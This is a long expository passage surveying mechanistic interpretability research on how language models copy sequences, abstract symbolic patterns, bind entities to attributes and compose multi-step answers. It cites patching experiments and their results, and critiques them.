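Researchers have used these methods to trace several behaviours of trained language models to particular attention heads. Some behaviours, such as copying a phrase that occurred earlier, require very little structure. Others require the model to separate a pattern from the tokens that fill it.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. Suppose a story mentions someone called "Zorbel Quint", later repeats "Zorbel", and each word is one token. At the second "Zorbel", an induction head puts most of its attention on "Quint", the token that followed the first "Zorbel", and copies it. The model then predicts "Quint", even though the name never appeared in its training text.

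Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson and others described induction heads in 2021 and 2022. The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies each token's identity one position forward, so in the name "Zorbel Quint", the vector at "Quint" also records that "Zorbel" came before it. When "Zorbel" appears again, the induction head matches it against these records and attends to "Quint". To find induction heads, researchers give a model the same 50 random tokens twice and measure how strongly each head attends from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first.

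An induction head works for any token, so it behaves more like a general rule than a memorized list. But the rule depends on a literal match and gives no prediction when the current token is new to the text. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might also do looser, more abstract matching.

### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

According to the Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery*, researchers began studying the entire circuit behind a task in 2022, while earlier work had mostly examined separate parts. One of the first such studies, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), explains how GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The model gets about 80% of such prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

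The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. Five of these classes produce the answer in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and so mark the name as repeated. Previous-token heads and induction heads detect the repetition by a second route.
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pick up this signal and reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John".
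3. Name-mover heads, also at the final "to", attend to the names in the prompt. Because the previous step suppresses "John", they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The other two classes are negative name movers, which lower the score of the right answer, and backup name movers, which take over when researchers disable the ordinary name movers.

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria: faithfulness (whether the circuit alone performs like the whole model), completeness (whether it includes everything the model uses for the task), and minimality (whether it contains anything unnecessary). With the other heads frozen at their average activations, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference between the two names. The tests supported the explanation but also revealed gaps in it.

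The indirect object identification circuit doesn't need grammatical roles, although the task appears to test them. It finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the one that is left, so it never has to represent Mary as the recipient of the drink. If both names occurred twice, this procedure would leave no name to output. The circuit may not be typical of other models. When Thavarasa and Sukumar looked for name-mover heads in Gemma-3-4B, the strongest one recovered only 0.27 of the difference between two prompts, so the computation seems to be spread over many heads.

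### A pattern made of arbitrary tokens

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task that does require a model to separate a pattern from its contents. A typical prompt has two complete lines and one incomplete line:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The third item on each line repeats the first (the ABA rule), so the answer is "ks". Under the other rule, ABB, the third item repeats the second, and the answer would be "ixe". Knowing which tokens usually go together doesn't help, because the tokens are random pieces of the model's vocabulary and none appears on more than one line. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues used the same kind of pattern in experiments with seven-month-old infants, and argued from the results that human cognition involves symbols.

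A literal induction head can't solve the ABA version because the last token is a separator, and the tokens that followed earlier separators mostly belong to other lines.

Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers of 64 heads each, completed 95% of 2,000 such prompts correctly. A model that had learned only that the answer appears on the last line would complete 50% correctly.

To explain this performance, Yang and colleagues proposed that three kinds of attention head act in sequence. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, mark the third item on each complete line with its role, A or B. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use these marks to predict the role of the missing item. Retrieval heads, in late layers, find the token with that role on the last line and copy it to the output.

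### Two prompt pairs for role and identity

To test this proposal, Yang and colleagues needed patches that would transfer a token's role without its identity, or its identity without its role. They used two kinds of prompt pair, shown here without the separators:

| Pair | Base prompt | Source prompt | Output if the patch works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ks ixe (answer: ks) | ilege iac iac / yi ptest ptest / ixe ks (answer: ks) | ixe |
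| Identity | iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ks ixe (answer: ks) | iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ixe ks (answer: ixe) | ixe |

In the role pair, the base prompt follows ABA and the source prompt follows ABB. The answer to both is "ks", so a patch that carries only the answer token has no effect. A patch that carries the role should make the model apply ABB to the last line of the base prompt and output "ixe", which is not the correct answer to either prompt. In the identity pair, both prompts follow ABA, so a patch that carries only the role has no effect, and one that carries the answer token should produce "ixe".

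The researchers also ran both tests with ABB as the base rule. They scored each patch by how far it shifted the logit difference towards the expected output. Unlike the recovery score, this measure isn't a share of the gap between the two prompts, so a patch can score above zero without changing the model's answer.

Patches from the role pair worked in early layers at the third item of each complete line, and in middle layers at the last token of the prompt. Patches from the identity pair also worked at the last token, but in later layers. These locations and their order match the proposal's predictions. The researchers then patched individual heads and kept only those whose scores passed a threshold, set so that the probability of even one head passing by chance was below 5%. A small fraction of the model's 5,120 heads passed.

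### How the three kinds of head work

At the third item of a line, a symbol abstraction head attends to the first item under ABA and to the second under ABB. According to the proposal, the head compares tokens to determine where to attend, but copies the matching item's position within the line. In the sum that the head adds to the residual stream, the weights $a_{ij}$ would depend on which tokens match, while the copied vectors $W x_j$ would carry only the position of item $j$. The output would then mean "same as the first item" or "same as the second item", whatever the tokens are.

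A symbolic induction head at the end of the prompt attends to the third items of the earlier lines and copies the role marked there. A retrieval head, also at the end, attends to the first or second item of the last line, depending on the predicted role, and copies the token itself. This corresponds to dereferencing in programming, where a program fetches whatever is stored at the location a pointer holds.

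The attention patterns of all three kinds of head matched these descriptions. Symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads showed their patterns more strongly on the second example line than on the first.

The researchers also compared each head's vectors across prompts that shared either roles or tokens. If a head encodes roles, its vectors should be similar whenever the role is the same, even if the tokens differ. The table shows how well each prediction correlated with the measured similarities, both for the content the head copies and for its output.

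| Kind of head | Copied content: role | Copied content: token | Output: role | Output: token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The first two kinds mostly encode roles and the third mostly encodes tokens, though the outputs of symbol abstraction heads also reflect which token is present. A linear probe could still distinguish A from B in the outputs of the first two kinds with more than 98% accuracy, even on prompts that shared no tokens with the prompts it was trained on.

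Symbolic induction heads seem to look up which role stood in the same place on earlier lines. This fits their name less well, since an ordinary induction head matches on the preceding token and a symbolic version might be expected to match on the preceding role. Yang and colleagues tested which of these the heads do, using longer rules such as AABA and ABCB. The heads' queries and keys correlated with position in the line at 0.63 and 0.73, but with the preceding role at only 0.33 and 0.29. Yang and colleagues point out that matching by position can handle more complex patterns than matching on the preceding role alone.

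In a final experiment on the same model, the researchers disabled heads one after another, starting with those that had the highest patching scores. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for each of the three kinds of head. When they disabled random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads to get the same effect.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the heads are necessary and sufficient for the task, where "sufficient" means that patching the heads changes the output in the predicted way. The test for GPT-2 small was stricter because the circuit had to do the task with the other heads frozen. Yang and colleagues report no such test, so the three kinds of head may depend on other components that they didn't identify.

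### Other models and other relations

The peer-reviewed version of the study adds 12 models, for a total of 13. The nine from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families were almost perfect on the task when given ten example lines, and all nine had significant heads of each kind, arranged in the same order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads. Yang and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may emerge only in models that are large enough or trained on enough data. Training data may matter more, since the smallest Gemma-2 model has the heads and isn't much larger than the biggest GPT-2. Symbol abstraction heads also form in transformers trained from scratch on a similar task, according to *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026).

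The GPT-2 models did have significant symbolic induction heads, which is a problem for the interpretation. If the symbol abstraction heads are missing, it isn't clear which roles the symbolic induction heads could be reading. A significant patching score therefore doesn't show, on its own, that a symbolic induction head works on abstract roles.

Yang and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1 70B on two kinds of analogy:

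- In letter analogies, the model sees examples such as "i j k" becoming "i j l" and must change a new string in the same way. It got 99.2% right when the last letter moved forward in the alphabet and 82.0% when the first letter moved back.
- In verbal analogies, the model sees word pairs that are either synonyms or antonyms and must complete a new pair. It preferred the right word to the one that the other relation would give in 77.0% of synonym problems and 88.4% of antonym problems.

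The same three stages appeared in both tasks, but often in different heads. In verbal analogies, symbolic induction heads' scores for synonyms and antonyms had a correlation of −0.63, so heads that mattered for one relation tended not to matter for the other. Symbol abstraction heads' scores on the ABA/ABB task had almost no correlation with their scores on verbal analogies (0.08). A single mechanism that handled roles in general should have produced much higher correlations.

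Attention heads alone can't solve the letter analogies because the answer includes a letter that the model has to compute. MLP layers had most of their effect after the retrieval heads, which suggests that the model first retrieves a letter and then computes its neighbour in the alphabet.

### Function vectors

Eric Todd and colleagues found heads in the middle layers that carry information about a task. When a prompt lists pairs such as "hot : cold" and "tall : short", these heads write a vector at the end of the prompt that represents the task of finding an opposite. They called it a function vector. Adding this vector to the activations on a prompt without examples can make the model carry out the task.

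To find the heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task. They then replace one head's output with its average over prompts with correct examples and measure how much the right answer's probability recovers.

Yang and colleagues computed this measure for every head in Llama-3.1 70B. It correlated at 0.86 with the score for symbolic induction heads, so the two methods pick out largely the same heads. That score correlated at only 0.11 with the standard measure of ordinary induction heads.

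Yang and colleagues take this to mean that function vectors can support symbolic computation. A simpler possibility is that the vector in the ABA task represents the instruction "repeat the first item". Like finding an opposite, this task need not involve a variable called A.

A function vector is abstract to the extent that it stays the same when a prompt expresses the same task in a different form. Todd and colleagues reported that their vectors worked in texts very unlike the original lists of examples. But in 2025, Gustaw Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same relation changed when an open-ended question became a multiple-choice one. They identified other heads whose outputs were more consistent across formats for verbal relations such as "antonym", but found no such representation for "previous" and "next". Thavarasa and Sukumar cite a 2026 follow-up by Opiełka's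 group, along with work by Mohammed Nadaf, as evidence that a vector can steer a model without encoding the task in a form that carries over to new settings.

### Rules with a condition

In their "dog" and "cat" experiments, Thavarasa and Sukumar studied how a model follows a rule stated in the prompt by testing a condition and then selecting a word. Their patches separated the two steps in Gemma-3-4B, where the result of the test appeared in earlier layers than the answer word.

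The result of the test has a similar representation in other models and languages. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B and two sizes of Gemma-3, each with the rule written in six languages. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language, a layer transferred the result of the test without transferring the answer word. The exception, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, narrowly missed a threshold the researchers had set in advance.

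Gemma-3-4B first evaluates a numeric condition at the number itself, in layers 14 and 15, and the result reaches the last token by layer 20. The same pattern appeared when the condition was whether a number was in the set {2, 3, 5, 7} or whether a letter was a vowel. Thavarasa and Sukumar tested each condition separately, so they can't say whether the model encodes "true" the same way for all of them. They also didn't patch between rules with different thresholds, which they say would settle whether the layers hold the result of the test or still carry the number.

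They found no equally general representation of the selection step. Almost exactly the same heads responded when the condition changed and when the rule's two output words swapped places. The direction that swapped "dog" and "cat" did not swap "fox" and "owl". It also worked with at least 97% accuracy when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, so it depends on the two words and not on the rule's language.

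This result seems to conflict with the retrieval heads in Llama-3.1 70B, which copy whatever token has the right role. But Thavarasa and Sukumar searched for the direction in the layer where patches start to transfer the answer word. If the model has already computed the answer word by that layer, any direction that changes the answer will be tied to particular words. A pointer might exist in an earlier layer, or in a head's attention pattern, and their search would have missed it.

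### Variables or positions

Yang and colleagues argue that their circuit has two defining properties of symbol processing: it represents a variable the same way whatever its value, and the variable points to content that the model stores elsewhere. They see this as evidence against the view that language models only approximate the statistics of their training text. They also think it partly vindicates Fodor and Pylyshyn, because it suggests that neural networks can acquire abstract reasoning only by developing their own symbols.

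The role-pair experiment is good evidence that the model both encodes and uses roles. The patch pushes the model towards a token that is correct for neither prompt, which is hard to explain if the patched heads carry only tokens. However, the claim that networks can succeed only in this way goes beyond the evidence. The four models that failed the task all belong to one old family, and the study didn't include a search for networks that solve it by other means.

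The task also can't show whether a model is tracking a variable or a position. Under both rules, A always stands for the first item on a line and B for the second, so "predict A" and "copy the first item" are the same instruction. The symbolic induction heads did turn out to match on position. Pointing to a position still counts as using a pointer, and conventional computers also find values by their location in memory, but a variable in the fuller sense would keep its identity when its position changed. Researchers could test this with lines of different lengths, so that A was sometimes the first item and sometimes the second.

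The proposal also depends on binding, because a retrieval head can find "ks" only if the model has already linked that token to the role A. Yang and colleagues assume that the model makes this link by adding a vector for the role at the token's position, as earlier work on binding suggests, but they didn't test this in their circuit.

In an earlier version of their paper, Yang and colleagues concluded that the model probably implements only an approximation of the proposed mechanism, because the outputs still contained information about specific tokens. In the later version, which includes the probe with more than 98% accuracy, they leave open whether the symbols are exact. They also note that human reasoning depends partly on content, so human symbols may be approximate too.

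A limitivist can cite the leftover token information, and an implementationalist can reply that the exact variable occupies a few directions of the vector and the token information occupies the others. The probe shows that such directions exist but not that later heads read them. Subspace patching could test whether they do by replacing only the vector's components along the directions the probe found and checking whether the model switches from one rule to the other.

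## How models bind and retrieve entities

Given the prompt "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a language model should continue with "Ann". The prompt contains two people and two foods, so the model can answer reliably only if it has linked "Ann" with "pie". The retrieval heads in the ABA task depend on the same kind of link. The model can't learn this link during training, as it learns that Paris is the capital of France, because Ann may love something else in the next prompt. It has to record the link in its activations while it processes the text.

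### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model puts the same tag, which they called a binding ID, on both members of a pair. If a prompt pairs people with foods, the model answers a question about Ann's food by looking for the food whose tag matches hers. The ID doesn't depend on the content of the pair, so the second pair gets the same ID in every prompt.

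Most of their experiments used Meta's LLaMA-30B and prompts in which two people live in the capitals of different countries. If Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, the model should answer "Bangkok" when asked for Bob's city.

The first experiment replaced the entire activation vectors at "France", Alice's country, in every layer with those at the first country of another prompt, and held the vectors at the later names and countries fixed. The model then answered the question about Alice with the new country's capital, and its answers about Bob didn't change. If the vectors at "France" had linked the country to Alice by recording her name, the replacement vectors would have carried a different name, and the model should have failed the question about Alice.

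Feng and Steinhardt also edited the position information that attention heads use, moving the two names past each other, and the answers hardly changed. When they moved the countries, whichever one came later got a somewhat higher score, regardless of whom it belonged to. They treat this as a bias and correct for it when measuring accuracy.

These swaps moved tag and content together. To separate them, Feng and Steinhardt assumed that the vector for content $a$ with tag $k$ is a simple sum:

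$$\Gamma(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)$$

If this is right, subtracting the average vector at the first country from the average vector at the second, over many prompts, cancels out the content and leaves $b(1) - b(0)$, the difference between the two tags. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples, added it to the first country's vectors and subtracted it from the second's. This should exchange the tags and leave the countries in place. The table gives the share of questions for which the model still chose the originally correct answer over the other.

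| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same length to the countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Swapping one set of tags reversed almost every answer, and swapping both sets restored the original answers. If the patches had merely damaged the model, swapping both sets would have done more damage than swapping one.

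The tags also carried over between tasks. In prompts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones estimated from other kinds of prompt. Accuracy was 0.87 with tags from prompts that listed all the names before all the countries, 0.80 with tags from prompts about people and foods, and 0.71 with tags from prompts about coloured shapes. The task's own tags gave 0.88, and random vectors gave 0.31, about chance.

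These results are good evidence that a model can store which name goes with which country separately from the names and countries themselves. The sum is also about the simplest way a model could encode role and filler. It avoids the binding problem because the model never has to add the two pairs together.

Models don't always use separate tags to bind entities. The tagging mechanism was more reliable in larger models, and the tests of it involved only two or three pairs. In a multiple-choice task that listed the options before the question, the model Tulu-13B stored each option's letter and text together in the vectors at the end of the option, instead of using separate tags.

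*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) cites a 2024 study suggesting that the tags encode order, so that the first pair in a prompt gets the first tag and the second pair gets the second. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's earlier test, in which positions hardly mattered. They changed where a vector appeared to be, but the vector kept the tag the model had already written into it.

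### Lookbacks and characters' beliefs

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced order tags through to the answer, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters in a restaurant each fill a container, and a question asks what one of them believes a container holds. For example, Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee.

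Prakash and colleagues found a recurring step they call a lookback. The model copies a piece of information to two tokens. The copy on the earlier token is the address, and that token also holds the payload, which is information the model may need later. The copy on the later token is the pointer. An attention head there turns the pointer into a query, finds the matching address and brings back the payload. An induction head, by contrast, relies on a single copy, at the token after the original. Lookbacks suit a model that processes a story before it gets the question, because it can store facts under an address without working out every possible answer in advance.

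For a question about Carla's cup, the process has four stages:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at the characters and containers encode their order. Carla is the second character and the cup is the second container.
2. In layers 33 to 38, these tags are also at the drink. The vector at "coffee" now holds an address (second character, second container) and a payload (second drink).
3. By layer 34, the tags for the Carla and the cup of the question have reached the last token as pointers. Attention matches them with the address and brings back "second drink".
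4. In layers 52 to 56, "second drink" serves as a new pointer, and the model fetches the word "coffee".

The most convincing evidence comes from patching at the last token. The base prompt is the story above, with the answer "coffee". The source prompt uses new drinks and puts Carla's sentence before Bob's, so the answer, say "tea", is now the first drink mentioned. Patches after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 test cases. Patches between layers 34 and 52 consistently made it answer "beer", which is wrong for both prompts. A vector that encodes "first drink" explains this, because beer is the first drink in the base story.

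The order tags at the characters and containers needed a more careful test because the address and the pointer both come from them. Changing the tags changes both copies, so they still match. When Prakash and colleagues changed the tags but held the drinks' vectors fixed, the addresses kept their old values and the model answered with the other drink.

Some stories add sentences about who can see whom. If Bob can see Carla, the model should name the contents of her cup when asked what Bob believes, and otherwise it should answer "unknown". Prakash and colleagues patched in activations from a story where one character could see the other. Patches at the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and patches at the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between these ranges, patching worked only when applied to both places. This fits the sentence holding an address and the later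 tokens holding a pointer to it. The payload is consistent with the order tag of the character being watched, but stories with only two characters can't settle this.

This is strong evidence about retrieval, and Prakash and colleagues also see it as strong evidence for a systematic solution to tracking beliefs. But each container in these stories is filled once, so a character either knows what it holds or doesn't, and when a story has no sentences about visibility, the model could answer by looking up who filled what. That lookup doesn't require a separate model of Bob's mind. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears on BigToM, another set of stories, and they caution against treating it as evidence of conscious reasoning.

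### One patch with three possible results

Both studies used two or three groups of words and asked about the last word in a group. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to twenty groups and asked about any word in them. They distinguish three ways in which a model could find the answer:

- The positional mechanism works out which group the question is about, such as the second, and retrieves the answer from that group. This is the order tag again.
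- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question. Asked what Ann loves, it retrieves the food bound to "Ann".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer word, wherever it is in the prompt.

The reflexive mechanism makes sense because information in a transformer flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can record that it belongs with Tim, so the lexical mechanism can answer "What does Tim love?" The vector at "Tim" can't record anything about tea, which comes later, so it has no address that "Who loves tea?" could match. Instead, the model creates a pointer to "Tim" at that token, copies it to "tea", and then copies it through the question to the last token. "Who loves pie?" is the same kind of question.

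To separate the three mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed prompt pairs in which each one predicts a different answer.

| | Base prompt | Source prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
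| Correct answer | tea | pie |

Researchers copied the vector at the last token from the source run into the base run, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. If the vector carries a position, it points to group 2, and the model should answer "jam" in the base run. If it carries the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale", which Ann loves in the base prompt. If it carries a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

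"Pie" is also the correct answer to the source prompt, so the patch would also produce it if the model had already retrieved the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore ran a version in which Ann loves cod in the source prompt and "cod" doesn't appear in the base prompt. A patch at the same layer didn't make the model answer "cod", which suggests that the vector held a pointer whose target was missing from the base prompt. The same patch one layer later did produce "cod", so the earlier result wasn't due to an inability to output words missing from the prompt.

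### Position fails in the middle of a list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the test on nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used ten tasks, including objects in boxes, musicians and their instruments, and entries in a Python dictionary. They tested two of the models on all ten tasks and the other seven on two.

With twenty groups in the prompt, the positional mechanism alone determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers matched none of the three predictions but came from groups near the one the mechanism pointed to, so the model still represented position in the middle of the list, but imprecisely.

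There, the model relied on the other two mechanisms instead. It used the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, the lexical one when it came last, and both when it fell between two other words. The pattern was much the same across models and tasks.

The blurring in longer lists could come from the length of the text rather than the number of groups. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler sentences until they matched the length of a list of twenty groups. The results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists, so the number of groups matters more than the length. Similarly, linear probes on the model's activations could distinguish the first and last groups but confused those in the middle, and more so as the list grew.

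The 20% figure is not an error rate, because only the patch puts the three mechanisms in conflict. In ordinary text, the second group, the group with Ann in it and the pointer to "pie" all lead to the same answer. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism agree with one of the other two, the model consistently gave the answer those two shared, so a weak positional signal does little harm as long as another signal can correct it.

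Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare the pattern with primacy and recency in human memory, the tendency to remember the first and last items of a list better than those in between. The curves have a similar shape, but the human curve measures how often people recall each item, while the models' curve measures how much weight one signal has relative to two others. The comparison would be closer if the model's unpatched answers also got worse for items in the middle, as researchers have found with long documents (the "lost in the middle" effect), though that still wouldn't show that the causes are similar.

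### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then turned the three mechanisms into a formula that predicts the model's answer after a patch. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The score of the candidate answer in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

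The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, with a width $\sigma$ that depends on $i_P$, so nearby groups also receive some score. The lexical and reflexive terms each add a weight to exactly one group. The weights and the width come from fitting the formula to data.

With twenty groups there are 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. For each combination, the researchers ran 150 patches and averaged the resulting probabilities. They fitted the formula on 70% of these averages and tested it on half of the rest. The score is the Jensen-Shannon similarity between predicted and actual probabilities, which is 1 if the two are identical and 0 if they don't overlap at all. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B on the music task:

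| Formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, exact position | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

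The full formula averages 0.95, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues report as "95% agreement." This means the predicted probabilities are very close to the real ones on average, not that the formula gets 95% of individual answers right. Scores were similar for Qwen2.5-7B and for a sports task, between 0.92 and 0.95.

The paper contrasts this with an average of 0.44 for what it calls the prevailing view, that position alone determines the answer. It tests a harsh version of that view, which puts all the probability on one group and so scores worse than a formula with no information. Position alone scores 0.69 to 0.84 if the signal is allowed to be imprecise. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms are clearly needed, but much of the gap between 0.44 and 0.95 comes from assuming that the positional signal is exact.

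The formula also doesn't explain why its weights take the values they do. It has a separate weight for every position that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms can point to. The researchers did find that a lexical signal got stronger when it pointed close to the positional one and weaker when it pointed close to the reflexive one.

To test less artificial text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler between the groups, using sentences such as "this is a known fact" that give the model nothing to bind. Gemma-2-2B behaved much as before even when the prompt was ten times longer. With more filler, the lexical mechanism lost influence and the positional one gained a little, though its signal became less precise. At 10,000 tokens there was almost no usable position information for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest that this may explain why models lose track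 of material in the middle of long documents, but they tested the idea on one small model and one task, so it is still a conjecture.

### Values in paintings, beliefs and memories

A link between an entity and an attribute can also hold in one context but not in another, as when a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier called such contexts mental spaces and argued that language sets them all up by the same operation, whether they are paintings, beliefs, past times or hypothetical situations. Formal semantics usually treats these contexts separately because they follow different logical rules.

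In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) propose that a language model keeps a value in the same slot for every context, and that a separate tag, the router, selects the context from which the model reads the value when answering a question. They used distributed alignment search to look for directions that control whether a model answers with the real colour or the alternative one.

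They trained these directions on one kind of context, such as hypothetical situations, and tested them unchanged on the others. Their transfer index is 0 if the directions do no better than random ones and 1 if they work as well as they did on the training context. The index was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. Belief was no more separate from the other contexts than they were from each other, although philosophers and semanticists often treat it as a special case.

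Steele and colleagues decided in advance that an index of 0.7 or more would count as evidence for one shared mechanism. Pythia passes easily. Qwen and Falcon3 barely pass, and each fell below the threshold for at least one of three random seeds, so "partly shared" seems a fairer description of those two than "one mechanism". In all three models, directions trained on paintings transferred less well than the other directions.

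Another concern is that the researchers patched Qwen2.5-3B at layer 34 of 36, just after the layers where they found the heads that write the colours to the output. A patch this late might change the answer directly without changing which context the model selects. A control experiment is evidence against this, because when the source prompt used a different colour, the model mostly switched to the colour that the base prompt gave for the selected context.

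The study also looked at nested contexts, such as what Alice used to believe. At the token for the colour, directions trained on her past belief controlled her present belief almost as well, which suggests that both use the same slot. At the question, directions for one belief had no effect on the other. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model makes a new router for the nested context. They found the same pattern in a painting of a photograph, a photograph of a painting and a painting inside a belief.

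Whether the new router is evidence of compositional structure depends on what it consists of. If the model built it from a part for "past" and a part for "belief", this would be a clear case of combination. If each nested context had its own unrelated router, the model would be using something like the separate vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object, with the same drawback. The method can't distinguish between these two possibilities, and Steele and colleagues leave the question open.

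### Compared with a variable in a program

The lexical mechanism works much like variable lookup in a program. After the lines `x = 4` and `y = 9`, the program finds the value of x by its name, regardless of which line came first. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* calls this mechanism perhaps the most intuitive, "correct" way to bind. In the patching example, Ann was in group 2 of the source prompt and group 1 of the base prompt, and the lexical mechanism still found what she loved. The ABA task couldn't show that this lookup works across positions, because its variables never changed position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments do show it, but only for cases in which the lexical mechanism determines the answer.

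The program's lookup is also exact, however many variables there are. But in the models, every additional group blurred the positional signal in the middle of the list, and the lexical signal faded as the text got longer. The probes suggest that some of this imprecision is already in the stored representation before the model reads it out, as a limitivist would expect. An implementationalist can point to the lexical and reflexive signals, which pick out exactly one group.

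A program also stores a variable's value once, and every line that reads the variable gets that value. Language models may not work this way. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule for sorting objects, under which blue and green ones go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. One set of directions changed the colour the model reported in every test but never changed the person it chose. Another set changed the person in every test and the reported colour in 32% of tests. The separation was less clear in Falcon3, where the colour directions also changed the person about half the time, and Pythia couldn't apply the rule at all. Qwen may still store the colour once, and the search may have found a direction close to each output. Thavarasa and Sukumar's results with "dog" and "cat" show that this risk is real. But if the two sets do reflect how the model uses the colour, changing the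 property it reports for an object needn't change the conclusion it draws from that property.

*Slot Machines* (2026) finds a similar limit. The vector at a single token can hold information about both the current entity and the previous one, but the models it tested could use the information about the previous one only in restricted ways. Newer frontier models can do a task on which those models were limited, so *Slot Machines* suggests they may bind entities in more sophisticated ways. Checking this with patching requires access to a model's activations, which companies that offer their models only through an API don't provide.

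## Whether models compute the intermediate steps of a multi-step task

Finding out what Ann loves takes one retrieval from the prompt. Other questions take two steps, and the second needs the result of the first. To give the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, a person recalls the author, John Boyne, and then his birth year, 1971. The answer is $g(f(x))$, where $x$ is the title, $f$ takes a book to its author and $g$ takes a person to a birth year. The middle answer is $f(x)$, John Boyne.

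A model that writes out its reasoning can name the author before giving the year, but a model that has to answer immediately must get from the title to the year in one pass through its layers. It might represent the author along the way, or it might have memorized the link between title and year, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's traveller memorizes a whole sentence from a phrase book. Both methods can produce the right year, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one it used.

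### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues reported that GPT-3 models often failed two-step questions even when they could answer each step separately, a failure they called the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured this gap in newer models on 18 tasks. Some tasks chain facts, such as finding the birth year of a book's author. Others transform words (find the antonym, then translate it into Spanish) or do arithmetic (add 100, then double). Each prompt contains a question and ten examples that show only inputs and final answers. Nothing in the prompt names the two steps.

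The gap is the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong, among those for which it gets each step right. For Llama 3 3B, it ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested the other models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples each.

| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B and 405B | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1B and 32B | 74% | 49% |
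| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
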